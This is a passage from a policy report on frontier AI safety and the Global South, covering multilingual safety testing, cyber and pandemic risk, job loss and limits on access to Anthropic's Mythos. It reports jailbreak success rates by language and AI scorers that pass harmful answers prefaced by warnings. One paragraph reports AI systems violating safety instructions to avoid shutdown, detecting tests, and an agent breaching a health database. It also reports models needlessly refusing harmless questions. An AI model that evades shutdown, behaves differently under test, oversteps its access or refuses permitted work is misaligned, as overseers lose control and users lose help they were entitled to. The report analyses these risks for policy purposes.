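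The best evidence that talk of catastrophe increases other concerns is the February experiment in Zurich's series. Its catastrophe headlines raised people's estimate of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points, almost two-thirds as much as they raised the estimate for catastrophe. The June result pointed the same way but was weaker and could easily have been chance. A small increase is plausible but not established.

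Other support is indirect. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as riskier preferred safety-first rules more strongly, including for workplaces and policing, but this correlation doesn't show that perceived risk caused the preference. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of existential risk was rising, though ChatGPT could have caused both.

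Campaigners have started to act as if the hypothesis were true. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on American focus groups from July and August. The message that worked with both conservatives and liberals started with present concerns such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and ended with catastrophe. This shows that people will accept the concerns as parts of one story, but not that any one of them strengthened the rest.

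Even if talk of catastrophe made people much more concerned about other harms, institutions might not give those harms more attention. The International AI Safety Report, for example, dropped bias and privacy from its 2026 edition, though its writers presumably still cared about both.

### How to test it on officials and budgets

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment on about 7,300 American state legislators. In late 2021, the researchers emailed them randomly varied messages and recorded who clicked on a link or signed up for a webinar. Stories, such as one about a man whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error, raised engagement by 30% compared with basic information about the organisation behind the emails. Stories about social harm drew as much engagement as those about the economy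 and competition with China.

Researchers could test the priority claim by sending similar briefings to officials at aid agencies and at finance and digital ministries in a dozen developing countries. Each official's briefing would cover catastrophe, present harms, both, or neither. Some months later, the researchers would ask the officials to divide a sum of money among frontier testing, help for people harmed by automated decisions, AI in local languages, and ordinary development projects such as rural electricity.

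With a fixed budget, any increase in spending on catastrophe requires cuts elsewhere, so the useful result would be which items officials cut. Half of the officials should also be able to request a larger total, because alarm can bring in new money. If the catastrophe briefing still led this group to cut clinics or appeals offices, that would be evidence of displacement. If they kept those items and asked for more money, the complement hypothesis would be more plausible. Because spending hypothetical money has no consequences, the researchers could also offer each official a real place at one of several training sessions held at the same time.

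Spending records would be harder to collect but more convincing. A researcher could list what governments and foundations spent on digital development, present harms and catastrophic risk from 2020 onwards, and compare funders that took up frontier safety after Bletchley with similar ones that did not. Without this comparison, a general cut in aid could look like displacement. For summits, the researcher could examine early drafts of the agenda and interview the people who removed items from it. Canada and Britain would be good places to start, since each government funds both AI4D and a safety institute.

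## Tests of AI models in neglected languages

AI models tend to be somewhat less safe in other languages than in English, and most safety research covers only English. This supports part of the objection, because people who speak neglected languages get weaker protection when they use the same product. But the problem also affects Japanese and Korean, so the divide isn't only between rich and poor countries.

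A low-resource language has little text available for training AI models, though it may have many speakers. Telugu and Hausa each have tens of millions of speakers but far less digital text than English.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests mainly with English examples, and rely on that training carrying over to other languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes whether it does so for low-resource languages as "heavily disputed". Some researchers have found that English safety training helps in other languages too. But Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) review 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and conclude that it often carries over badly. The usual explanation is that a model that saw little Hausa, for example, in its early training understands the language too poorly for later safety training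 to help much.

### How a multilingual safety test works

The basic method has four steps:

1. Testers choose a set of requests, some harmful and some innocent.
2. Translators put every request into each language, and native speakers check the results.
3. The testers give all the versions to the same model.
4. People, or a second AI model, score each answer for whether it would help someone do harm, whether it is accurate and relevant, and whether the model refused.

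Tests should score refusal separately from safety, because a model that refuses to tell a nurse the normal dose of a common medicine has failed, even though its answer contains nothing dangerous.

Translation can spoil a test. In one exercise, Canadian reviewers scored Cantonese answers by Canadian law. A request about violating the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer made sense, because the copyright had expired in Canada.

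Nonsense answers are a bigger problem. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that basic failures of grammar can distort safety scores in weakly supported languages. In the exercise with the Canadian reviewers, a model answered a Telugu question about a man in Yokohama with garbled text about a film star, followed by English paragraphs about Reese Witherspoon. That answer would not help a criminal, but only because the model's Telugu was so bad. The model could become more dangerous if its Telugu improved and its safeguards did not.

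### The safety institutes' joint test

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of that exercise, the main joint language test by the network of AI safety institutes. The institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The full set had 699 requests, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and deliberate attempts to override a model's safeguards. Some languages had only part of the set.

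On average, human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Scores in other languages were usually a little lower than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of the English score. The gap was wider for deliberate attempts to override the safeguards. In Japan's tests, such attempts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%.

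Both models handled privacy worse in English than in some other languages, and the overall gap between English and French was only about 1%. French and English are official languages in much of Africa, so the people there with the weakest protection are probably those who speak neither language, and they also tend to be poorer.

Kiswahili was the only African language in the test, and Kenya's institute reviewed the answers. On some kinds of request in Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points. When someone tried to override the safeguards, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time, as in Japanese and Korean. The Kenyan reviewers found answers that mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the question or answered a different one. One answer gave some of the steps for an illegal act before pointing out that it was illegal.

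These results are only indicative. The institutes tested two models, mostly ran each test once, and had few reviewers per language. The reviewers could also see which model they were scoring and the automated scorer's result, which may have influenced their scores.

Human reviewers judged 111 of 800 Japanese answers unacceptable, but the AI scorer caught only 52 of them. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. Reliable tests therefore still need native speakers, which makes it hard to test hundreds of languages cheaply, and Africa alone has more than 2,000.

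The exercise also bears on the authorship claim. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The requests came from existing collections by MLCommons, an industry group, the American company Meta and a Japanese research institute. Kenya's reviewers could judge how well the models did, but the list of harms came from elsewhere. It had a category for intellectual property but none for medical advice, and a Kenyan health ministry might well have chosen differently.

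### How much safety research covers only English

Two surveys found that safety papers and datasets for language models are mostly English-only. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024. Of those published in 2024, 118, or 77%, covered only English, and 35 covered other languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a separate survey by Röttger and colleagues, in which 113 of 144 safety datasets, or 78%, were only in English.

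In a review led from the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cameroon, Lemofouet and colleagues describe several sets of safety tests for South and Southeast Asian languages but only three for African ones. One of the three covers Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, and another mainly tests whether models tell the truth.

These counts show that safety research has neglected many people, but they don't show that fear of catastrophe is the reason. Researchers would have reason to favour English even if nobody worried about extinction, because English data is easy and cheap to find and they can check English answers themselves.

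### Whether the gap has narrowed

The most dramatic results come from older models that companies have since replaced several times. In 2023, researchers reported that the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, failed as much as 79% of the time in low-resource languages but less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones. Around the same time, another team found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

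The gaps in the institutes' test look much smaller, but that doesn't show progress, because the institutes used different models, languages and requests. They finished the test by February 2025, so it is also nearly two years old.

More recent work suggests the problem has continued. In July 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in its *Preliminary Report* that models "produce unsafe outputs more readily in low-resourced languages" than in English. Lemofouet and colleagues called the gap "persistent" a month later, although many of the studies they reviewed tested older models.

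*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages with more than 1.2 billion speakers in total. It found that safety verdicts on the same request agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time, but agreement across 12 languages may be a very strict standard. If agreement means that all 12 verdicts must match, and each language independently has an 85% chance of getting the usual verdict, all 12 would get it only about 14% of the time (0.85<sup>12</sup>). The kinds of error are more informative than this rate. Some models let harmful answers through, while others refused harmless requests in low-resource scripts.

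The strongest models on sale in December 2026 came out after all of these studies. They may well be better, since models have improved at almost everything else, but their safeguards have not necessarily improved equally in Hausa and English. The gap probably still exists, but its size in the best current models is unknown.

Some remedies look affordable. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi project in which 40,000 carefully filtered training examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones, but they add that researchers have barely tested such methods in African languages. Adapting a model to a new language can also accidentally weaken its safeguards, even when the training data is harmless, so each of the locally adapted open-source models that the South Centre wants would need its own safety test.

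### Antibiotics and insecticides

Orembo's example of antibiotics mistranslated as insecticides comes from the UN panel's preliminary report. She adds that such translations have also confused categories of disease. The example shows how serious such a mistake can be, but she does not name the language or the translation system, or say how often the errors occurred.

A typical safety test might miss this error because it mostly checks whether a model helps with harmful requests, and a patient's request to translate a prescription is harmless. To catch it, the tester would have to score the accuracy of ordinary medical answers, with help from someone who knows both the language and the medicine.

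Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave another example at a meeting summarised in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Speakers of some local languages describe a pregnant woman's waters breaking with a phrase that literally means "thrown away water", and a system that translated it word for word could miss an emergency.

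Medical AI can also work in these languages. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that health workers in Rwanda responded positively to a clinical tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda. But the better evidence that such tools improve patients' health comes from a tool in Kenya that worked in English.

### Where the two agendas overlap

A language gap already harms the people who speak the neglected language, and it also weakens the safeguards on frontier AI for everyone else. If a model is more likely to help with a cyberattack or a pathogen in one language than in another, the victims could live anywhere. So even a British official who cares only about catastrophic risk has a good reason to pay for tests in Kiswahili, which would also benefit Kenyans.

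This makes it harder to argue that work on frontier risk must take away from work on present harms. It also supports Ee and Kraprayoon's argument for involving people who know local languages and local crime. The UN panel gives the example of an East African scam that uses mobile money and local languages, which a tester in London might not think to include.

But the two groups could agree on the tests and still want different remedies. The cheapest way for a company to fix weak safeguards in Hausa might be to make the model refuse far more questions in that language, including a nurse's harmless question about an infection. This would reduce the frontier risk but give Hausa speakers a worse product. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri have already found needless refusals in some models, so testers should count them as failures alongside harmful answers.

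Other harms have little or nothing to do with language:

| Problem | Could a language test find it? | Would fixing it reduce frontier risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps with crimes more readily in one language | Yes | Yes |
| A model refuses harmless questions | Yes | No |
| A translator confuses antibiotics with insecticides | Yes, if testers check accuracy | Very little |
| A welfare system cuts people off with no right of appeal | No | No |
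| Police use accurate facial recognition against government critics | No | No |

The last two are deployment risks, which would remain even if a model's Amharic were perfect. Chenai Chair, from the Masakhane African Language Hub, gave a less obvious example at the meeting where Sibande spoke. She suggested that a farming assistant with a male voice might increase violence against women in places with high gender inequality. This could happen even if the assistant's advice were correct and fluent, so researchers would have to study the households that use it.

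### Producing the evidence locally

The Global South AI Safety Research Network, formally the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, launched at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab and a centre at IIT Madras in India, ITS Rio in Brazil, and the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa. Urvashi Aneja, who heads Digital Futures Lab, made much the same case for the network as Orembo makes for a regional safety institute.

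The network announced five projects for its first year:

- tests of how models perform in many languages
- a classification of harms related to gender, as a basis for reporting incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, including for effects on jobs
- an assessment of whether AI tools help doctors and other health workers

Only the first is mainly about language. The guidance for buyers may matter most for deployment risk, because a ministry could refuse to buy a welfare system that has no appeals process. In May the network also announced a Global South AI Safety Report. Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* describes it as a study of how people across the region build, use and maintain AI systems, and of the resulting safety risks.

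These are still only plans, and the network faces difficulties. Chair said Masakhane works on only 50 of Africa's languages. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how anyone could keep up careful, community-led testing across thousands of languages. Microsoft promised infrastructure and data, which would help with the cost but could make it awkward for the network to publish bad results about the company's products.

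Companies may also supply some of the missing evidence. Abhishek Singh, who leads India's AI programme, said leading developers had agreed at the summit to share data on how people use their models and to develop multilingual performance tests. If they publish separate safety results for each language, outsiders could see whether the gap has narrowed. But Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant complained at the launch that companies face "no penalty" for being unsafe, and the New Delhi commitments are voluntary.

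## Evidence on who would bear the harm from frontier AI

Many poorer countries would probably lose a larger share of their income to an AI-assisted cyberattack than rich countries would, and they might fare worse in a pandemic. This supports the universal-risk reply, although most of the evidence comes from past disasters in which AI played little or no part. The case is less clear for job loss, where there is little evidence from the countries that could lose the most.

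In full, the universal-risk reply runs roughly as follows:

1. Some harms from frontier AI would cross borders, so they could reach countries that don't build it.
2. Many of those countries have less money, fewer specialists and weaker public services with which to protect themselves and recover.
3. Their governments can't remove the danger alone, because foreign companies build and run the models.
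4. Limits on dangerous models therefore protect these countries, perhaps even more than they protect the countries that impose them.

The second step makes this version stronger than the one from Bletchley, where the only claim was that the risks were international. It is also the step that evidence can test most directly.

The third step is hard to dispute. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) points out that users can get round a national ban with a virtual private network, and that the data centres running a model may be abroad. Even a perfectly enforced ban in Malawi would not stop a criminal elsewhere from using a model to attack a Malawian bank.

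### Six reasons for the Global South to worry

A Canadian think tank, CIGI, published that paper, but three of its five writers have worked with Africa's ILINA Program. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that can do economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. In 2024 they expected such systems within five to ten years, and gave six reasons for concern:

| Harm | Why the Global South is at particular risk, according to Abungu and colleagues |
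|---|---|
| Economic decline | Companies could automate work they now send abroad, and most of the gains would go to countries that build AI |
| Armed conflict | These regions already have more wars, and foreign powers supply weapons to the fighters |
| Authoritarian rule | Many countries have weak courts, underfunded civil society groups and recent histories of dictatorship |
| Manipulation | People trust technology more and have had less schooling |
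| Loss of cultural influence | Developers train models mostly on Western text and preferences |
| Mass death caused by AI with harmful goals | The danger is worldwide, but it is especially unjust to die from a technology that mainly benefits others |

Only the last of these threatens every country in much the same way. The others depend on local conditions, and several overlap with what critics call present harms. Someone who thinks rich countries worry too much about extinction could accept most of the entries in the table.

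The argument about war is one of the more convincing. Sceptics say that armed groups in poor countries lack the knowledge and computing power to use advanced AI weapons. Abungu and colleagues answer that these groups could get such weapons from foreign backers or smugglers, or by adapting commercial products. They cite accusations that Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates supplied drones and weapons to the two sides in Sudan. The new UN bodies on AI can't address this danger because they don't cover military uses.

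They are also right that AI could change authoritarian rule. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who relied on AI-controlled weapons would have less reason to fear that.

The evidence on manipulation is weaker. It consists mainly of surveys in which people in countries such as Brazil and India expressed more trust in AI, and studies that link education to resistance to misinformation. Neither shows that a chatbot would manipulate Indians more easily than Americans. A quarter of the world's people are still offline, according to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and a chatbot can't easily reach them. Low use of AI offers some protection against several of these harms, but it also means missing out on its benefits.

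### Safety as a help to development

Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that safety and security are conditions for lasting development as well as ways to avoid harm, because people won't use technology they distrust and investors avoid unpredictable places. They want poorer countries to build their own capacity for safety and security work and to take part in making international rules.

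One of their examples is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile money service, which they say spread because strong security and institutional backing reassured users. Trust surely mattered, but M-PESA began in 2007, before Kenya had a law on mobile payments. Its history is clearer evidence for making products secure than for setting strict rules in advance.

Another example is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated. Wiaterek and colleagues blame a failure to consider local risks, such as environmental hazards and limited engineering capacity. A supporter of nuclear power might reply that fears about safety left the country with a large bill and no electricity, but both could agree that examining the site properly before building would have cost less.

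These examples count against the idea that all money spent on safety is taken from development. But they concern the safety of technology that a country uses itself. Kenya could have a secure payment system without any limits on frontier models in California, so the case for those limits has to be based on dangers that cross borders.

### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks provide the best evidence, because researchers can measure what models can do and how past victims coped. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, collects results for Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and released it only to selected partners.

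Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on tasks that required finding and exploiting a planted flaw. Mythos solved 68.6% of the expert-level tasks, more than any earlier model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks later, solved 71.4%. The institute also gave each model ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, and both models took over the whole network in some attempts.

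A full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated what that would cost at the prices of mid-2026:

| Model | Cost of one full attack |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $5,000 to $10,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 or GPT-5.5 | About a fifth as much |
| Cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek | As little as $50 to $100 |

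These are the costs of running an attack, whether or not it works. If a cheap model succeeded once in every hundred attempts at $100 each, a successful attack would cost $10,000 on average. The bulletin gives no success rates for the cheapest models, so the bottom row does not show that $50 is enough to break into a bank.

The falling cost of attacks could still matter a lot for poorer countries. A criminal who has to pay a skilled team for several weeks will look for a rich victim, but if an attack costs a few hundred dollars, a small savings bank in a poor district may be worth attacking.

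The BIS bulletin also reports the number of newly published software flaws that experts rate as critical, meaning at least 9 on a 10-point severity scale. There were about seven a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25, and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. Mythos and similar models may explain part of the recent jump, but the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws have also grown.

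A rising count of discovered flaws can be good news, because developers can then fix them. Monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos. But a fix protects only those who install it, and attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was. A bank with a full-time security team might install it that night, while a rural lender with one technician might take months. Faster discovery could therefore make the bank safer and leave the rural lender more exposed.

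Aldasoro and colleagues see a similar imbalance between attackers and defenders in general, because a defender has to protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in May that poorer countries "may be disproportionately exposed" to attackers who look for weak defences, according to Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* (2026). FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* reports that the IMF has also found that rules and plans for financial cybersecurity in these countries are often inadequate. Many have no national strategy or specific regulations for it.

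That is good evidence of weak preparation, but the IMF's statement about what losses "may" occur is still a prediction. In 2024 the IMF said cyber incidents had not been systemic so far, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024).

A 2024 ransomware attack in India shows how an attack on one supplier can affect many poor customers. Ransomware locks a victim's files until someone pays. The attack hit C-Edge Technologies, which supplies small cooperative and rural banks. NPCI, which runs India's retail payment systems, announced on 31 July that it had cut C-Edge off to protect everyone else (*Interruption in retail payments*, 2024). Nearly 300 banks lost their connection, about a fifth of India's cooperative and regional rural banks, according to Reuters' *Small Indian banks back online after ransomware attack, payments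 authority says*. Their customers couldn't make digital payments or withdraw cash.

Service resumed the next day, after an outside auditor checked the systems. NPCI (2024) found that the ransomware had not reached the banks' own computers. An official quoted in Rediff's *Ransomware Attack Hits C-Edge, Disrupts Banking Services* said the banks handled less than 1% of India's payment volume. That figure is reassuring about the national economy, but it doesn't measure the harm to a farmer who could not withdraw money that day.

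The case is evidence of capacity as well as weakness, because India had an organisation that could isolate the supplier quickly and experts who could inspect it. Costa Rica fared much worse in 2022, when ransomware hit more than 20 government agencies and led to a national emergency. Wiaterek and colleagues put the cost at about 2.4% of the country's annual GDP. Costa Rica is considerably richer per person than India, so income is only a rough guide to how well a country will cope. The attacks differed in scale, though, so a direct comparison is unfair.

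### The same attack in two countries

In a hypothetical example, countries A and B use the same payment software, and one attack disables it in both on the same morning. Each country loses 20% of its normal daily income while the software is down.

Country A has separate backups and a trained response team, so it recovers in one day. Country B kept its backups on the network that the attackers locked and has to wait for foreign specialists, so it takes 20 days.

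| | Yearly income per person | Length of outage | Loss per person | Loss in days of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | $40,000 | 1 day | $22 | 0.2 |
| Country B | $2,000 | 20 days | $22 | 4 |

Daily income in country B is $2,000 ÷ 365, or about $5.50. Losing 20% of that for 20 days costs $22. The dollar loss per person is the same in both countries, but as a share of income it is 20 times larger in country B. A report that gave only dollars would make the attack look equally bad in both.

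Country B might depend less on digital payments, which would reduce its loss. If most people there use cash and the outage cost only 5% of income each day, country B would lose one day's income per person instead of four, which is still five times country A's loss.

Halving the chance of an attack would halve country B's expected loss. Shortening the outage from 20 days to five would cut the loss from each attack by three-quarters, and would help just as much after an attack that didn't involve AI. An official in country B could therefore agree that frontier AI is dangerous and still give backups and trained staff priority for the next million dollars.

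In the IMF note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) recommend that institutions invest in limiting how far a breach can spread and in recovering better, alongside closer international coordination. Prevention matters much more for dangers that nobody can recover from.

### Pandemics

Researchers don't know how much AI raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic. According to the UN panel, studies show that AI is gradually reducing the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but the extent of the danger is still poorly understood. COVID-19 is better evidence of who would suffer in a pandemic than of how likely one is.

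The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would be expected in normal times. Lower-middle-income countries, which include India, had 53% of these excess deaths but only a little over 40% of the world's people. High-income countries had 15% of the deaths and about 16% of the people.

The poorest countries had about 9% of the world's people but an estimated 4% of the excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. The estimate is uncertain because many of these countries keep incomplete death records. Their populations are young, and COVID-19 mostly killed older people. A pathogen that killed young adults, as the 1918 influenza did, would remove this advantage.

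Access to COVID-19 vaccines closely followed national income. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. If an engineered virus were deadlier than COVID-19 at every age, a similar delay in vaccination could cause far more deaths.

Evidence from COVID-19 supports the claim that poorer countries have less protection, but not that the poorest countries always suffer most. It also suggests that stopping a dangerous pathogen before release would especially benefit countries that expect to wait for a vaccine.

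### Loss of human control

If an AI system escaped human control, the risk to people in a given country would depend little on whether that country built it. Software can run on rented computers in many countries and reach anything connected to the internet. An agent seeking money or computing power could take it wherever defences were weakest. An OpenAI agent built outside Australia got into the country's database of health statistics.

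The panel reports that AI systems in laboratory tests have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and that reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems are lacking. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A country that only buys AI services has even less evidence, because it usually depends on what the developer chooses to disclose.

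In a limited incident, the losses would probably be as unequal as those from an ordinary cyberattack. A hospital with paper records might keep working while one with digital records closed, but the paper-based hospital would still need medicines and fuel that suppliers order and pay for through computer networks.

The worst case that Abungu and colleagues consider is human extinction, from which even rich countries could not recover. The phrase "universal risk" is most accurate for this case. How much weight the case deserves depends on how likely extinction is, and estimates of that are disputed.

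### Job loss

Abungu and colleagues argue that job losses would spread to poorer countries through trade, because many of these countries compete by offering cheaper labour, for example in IT services and telemarketing. If a model can do the work for less, a company may end its contract abroad and automate the job at home. The researchers expect advanced robots to replace factory workers in the same way later.

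Workers who lose their jobs to AI are harder to compensate when the gains go to another country. Suppose an American company replaces a call centre in Manila with an AI system. Workers in the Philippines lose their wages, while the savings go to the company and perhaps its customers in the United States. The American government could tax those gains to help workers who lose their jobs, but the Philippine government could not easily tax them.

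There is much less evidence on how far this has already happened. The panel cites American data in which employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, in occupations exposed to AI. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Neither country's economy depends mainly on doing office work for other countries. The panel warns that research on AI and jobs is concentrated in rich countries, large firms and formal employment. It also warns about "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about AI, which can include blaming it for layoffs with other causes.

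The available research on developing countries measures exposure, meaning how many jobs consist of tasks that AI could do or change. According to the panel, the IMF found lower exposure in emerging and developing economies than in rich ones. A study of Latin America by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank found that exposed workers were mostly urban, educated and in formal jobs. So a smaller share of workers may be at risk in these countries, but those workers hold some of the best jobs, and governments may depend heavily on their taxes.

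A better study would follow hiring at call centres and software firms in Manila, Bengaluru and Nairobi. Within each firm, it would compare jobs whose tasks AI models do well with jobs whose tasks they do badly. If hiring fell only in the first group, that would be much stronger evidence of displacement by AI than a company's announcement that AI had made its staff redundant.

Job loss also has little to do with the usual case for frontier safety testing. A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon could still replace call centre staff. A general slowdown in AI development would give those workers more time, but tests for dangerous abilities would not.

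### The UN panel's finding on unequal risk

In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that the Global South is "disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse risks" because it has less capacity to limit harm and recover. The panel also cited reliance on foreign software and gaps in data that make AI systems work less well locally. It added that the environmental effects of AI, such as electronic waste and demand for minerals, fall disproportionately on these countries.

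This is the most authoritative statement of the claim about unequal harm. The panel describes its report as a broad consensus among its members, about half of whom come from developing countries, so the finding is harder to dismiss as a Western view.

However, the references behind it are weak. For the finding about misuse, the report cites a dataset of cultural stereotypes. For the broader finding, it cites an article on "AI colonialism", another on AI's water use, and an outlook for critical minerals. None of these compares how well countries recover from cyberattacks or pandemics. The finding is probably right, given the IMF's concerns and the record on vaccines, but it is closer to expert judgment than measurement. The panel calls the report preliminary and plans a fuller one in 2027.

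### Who writes the limits and who pays for them

If the universal-risk reply is right about all of these dangers, governments would have a strong reason to limit frontier AI, and poorer countries would have a strong reason to want them to. But that wouldn't show that officials in Washington, London or Brussels should set the limits.

Unequal losses may strengthen the case for countries to decide together how much risk is acceptable. In the two-country example, an attack costs people in country A about five hours' income and people in country B four days'. If only country A's officials set the limit, they may choose one that is too loose for country B. This is the opposite of what critics of AI safety often fear, which is that rich countries will impose rules that are too strict for everyone else.

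Abungu and colleagues recommend that Global South governments appoint expert groups on highly capable AI, address it in national policies, and form coalitions to press Western governments and leading companies. These steps could give the Global South more influence, but the companies and their home governments would still make the main decisions.

The universal-risk reply also leaves open who should pay to reduce the risk. If whoever creates a danger should pay to reduce it, most of the bill would go to AI companies and the countries where they operate. Another principle, that whoever benefits from protection should pay for it, could mean charging poorer countries more if applied strictly, because according to the reply they would benefit most. Most people would probably find this unfair, since those countries didn't create the risk and can least afford the cost, but the reply contains no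 principle of fairness that rules it out.

Besides the burden of testing, limits on AI can delay useful models. If a rule delays a model that could help nurses diagnose illness, patients in a country with few doctors may lose more than patients in a rich one. The same country could also gain more from the rule if it prevented a pandemic. To weigh the loss against the gain, a government would need to know how likely the pandemic was, how much the rule reduced that chance, and what its own patients would go without during the delay.

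## Cases where access was limited in the name of safety

The strongest evidence that safety measures limit poorer countries' access to AI is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026 because of how well it could hack. Nearly all the organisations publicly known to have it in the first two months were American. India is the only developing country that press reports list as gaining access in June, and most other cyber defenders had to wait until later in the year. American limits on chip exports are weaker evidence, because the strictest quotas for developing countries never took effect.

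### The first two months

Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) that eleven partners would use its Mythos model to find and fix flaws in important software. All eleven were American, and they included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

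The company had good reason to be cautious. Mostly without human guidance, Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

Indian payment companies soon asked for access to Mythos to test their own systems. Bloomberg Law's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) named three of them on 17 April: Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97, which owns the payment app Paytm.

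Europeans were also waiting for access to Mythos. Sims, Azhar and Bautzer (2026) reported in *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* that five large American banks had the model, while senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European institution that did. The Irish Times reported in *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* that some European regulators complained they had not been kept informed. Britain was an exception, since its AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. Early access therefore separated the United States from almost every other country, rich or poor.

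Christian Sewing, who runs Deutsche Bank, said that everyone wanted the model but that it was right to limit access for the time being. This means more from a German bank than from an American one, which would lose nothing by saying it.

In June, Adrian and colleagues at the IMF described AI's cyber risks to financial stability as "material, nonlinear, and rapidly escalating". The IMF had already warned that poorer countries might be more exposed. These countries had weak defences before Mythos existed, and being the last to get a tool that finds flaws would make the problem worse.

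### India gains access

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It refused to name the organisations or the countries, according to the trade publication IDM. The *Financial Times* obtained a list of 14 countries, which Business Today (2026) reproduces. Eight are European, and the others are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and India. At least two countries are missing from the list, so India may not be the only developing country included.

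Fewer than ten Indian organisations got access, after the country's software industry association and IT ministry had both sought it, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. Business Today cites a Bloomberg report that these would include two technology companies, Infosys and TCS, and the government's cyber response team, CERT-In. Neither article mentions the three payment companies that had asked in April. So at least one developing country probably got the model, eight weeks after the first partners.

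Anthropic's way of choosing partners may have worked against smaller countries. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Only about 16 countries have that many inhabitants, so a system that served all of Rwanda and nobody else would fall far short of that figure, even if its failure stopped every payment in the country. Choosing partners this way makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible through a few partners. It also favours companies that sell software worldwide, including to customers in Rwanda.

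### The American order against foreign users

A week later Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse. The South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) described it as the most powerful model the company had made for wider use. The safeguards were meant to block hacking, so Fable could not fully meet the needs of a security team that had to test an attack on its own systems. Anthropic kept a more restricted model, Mythos 5, for selected organisations.

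On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off the models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models.

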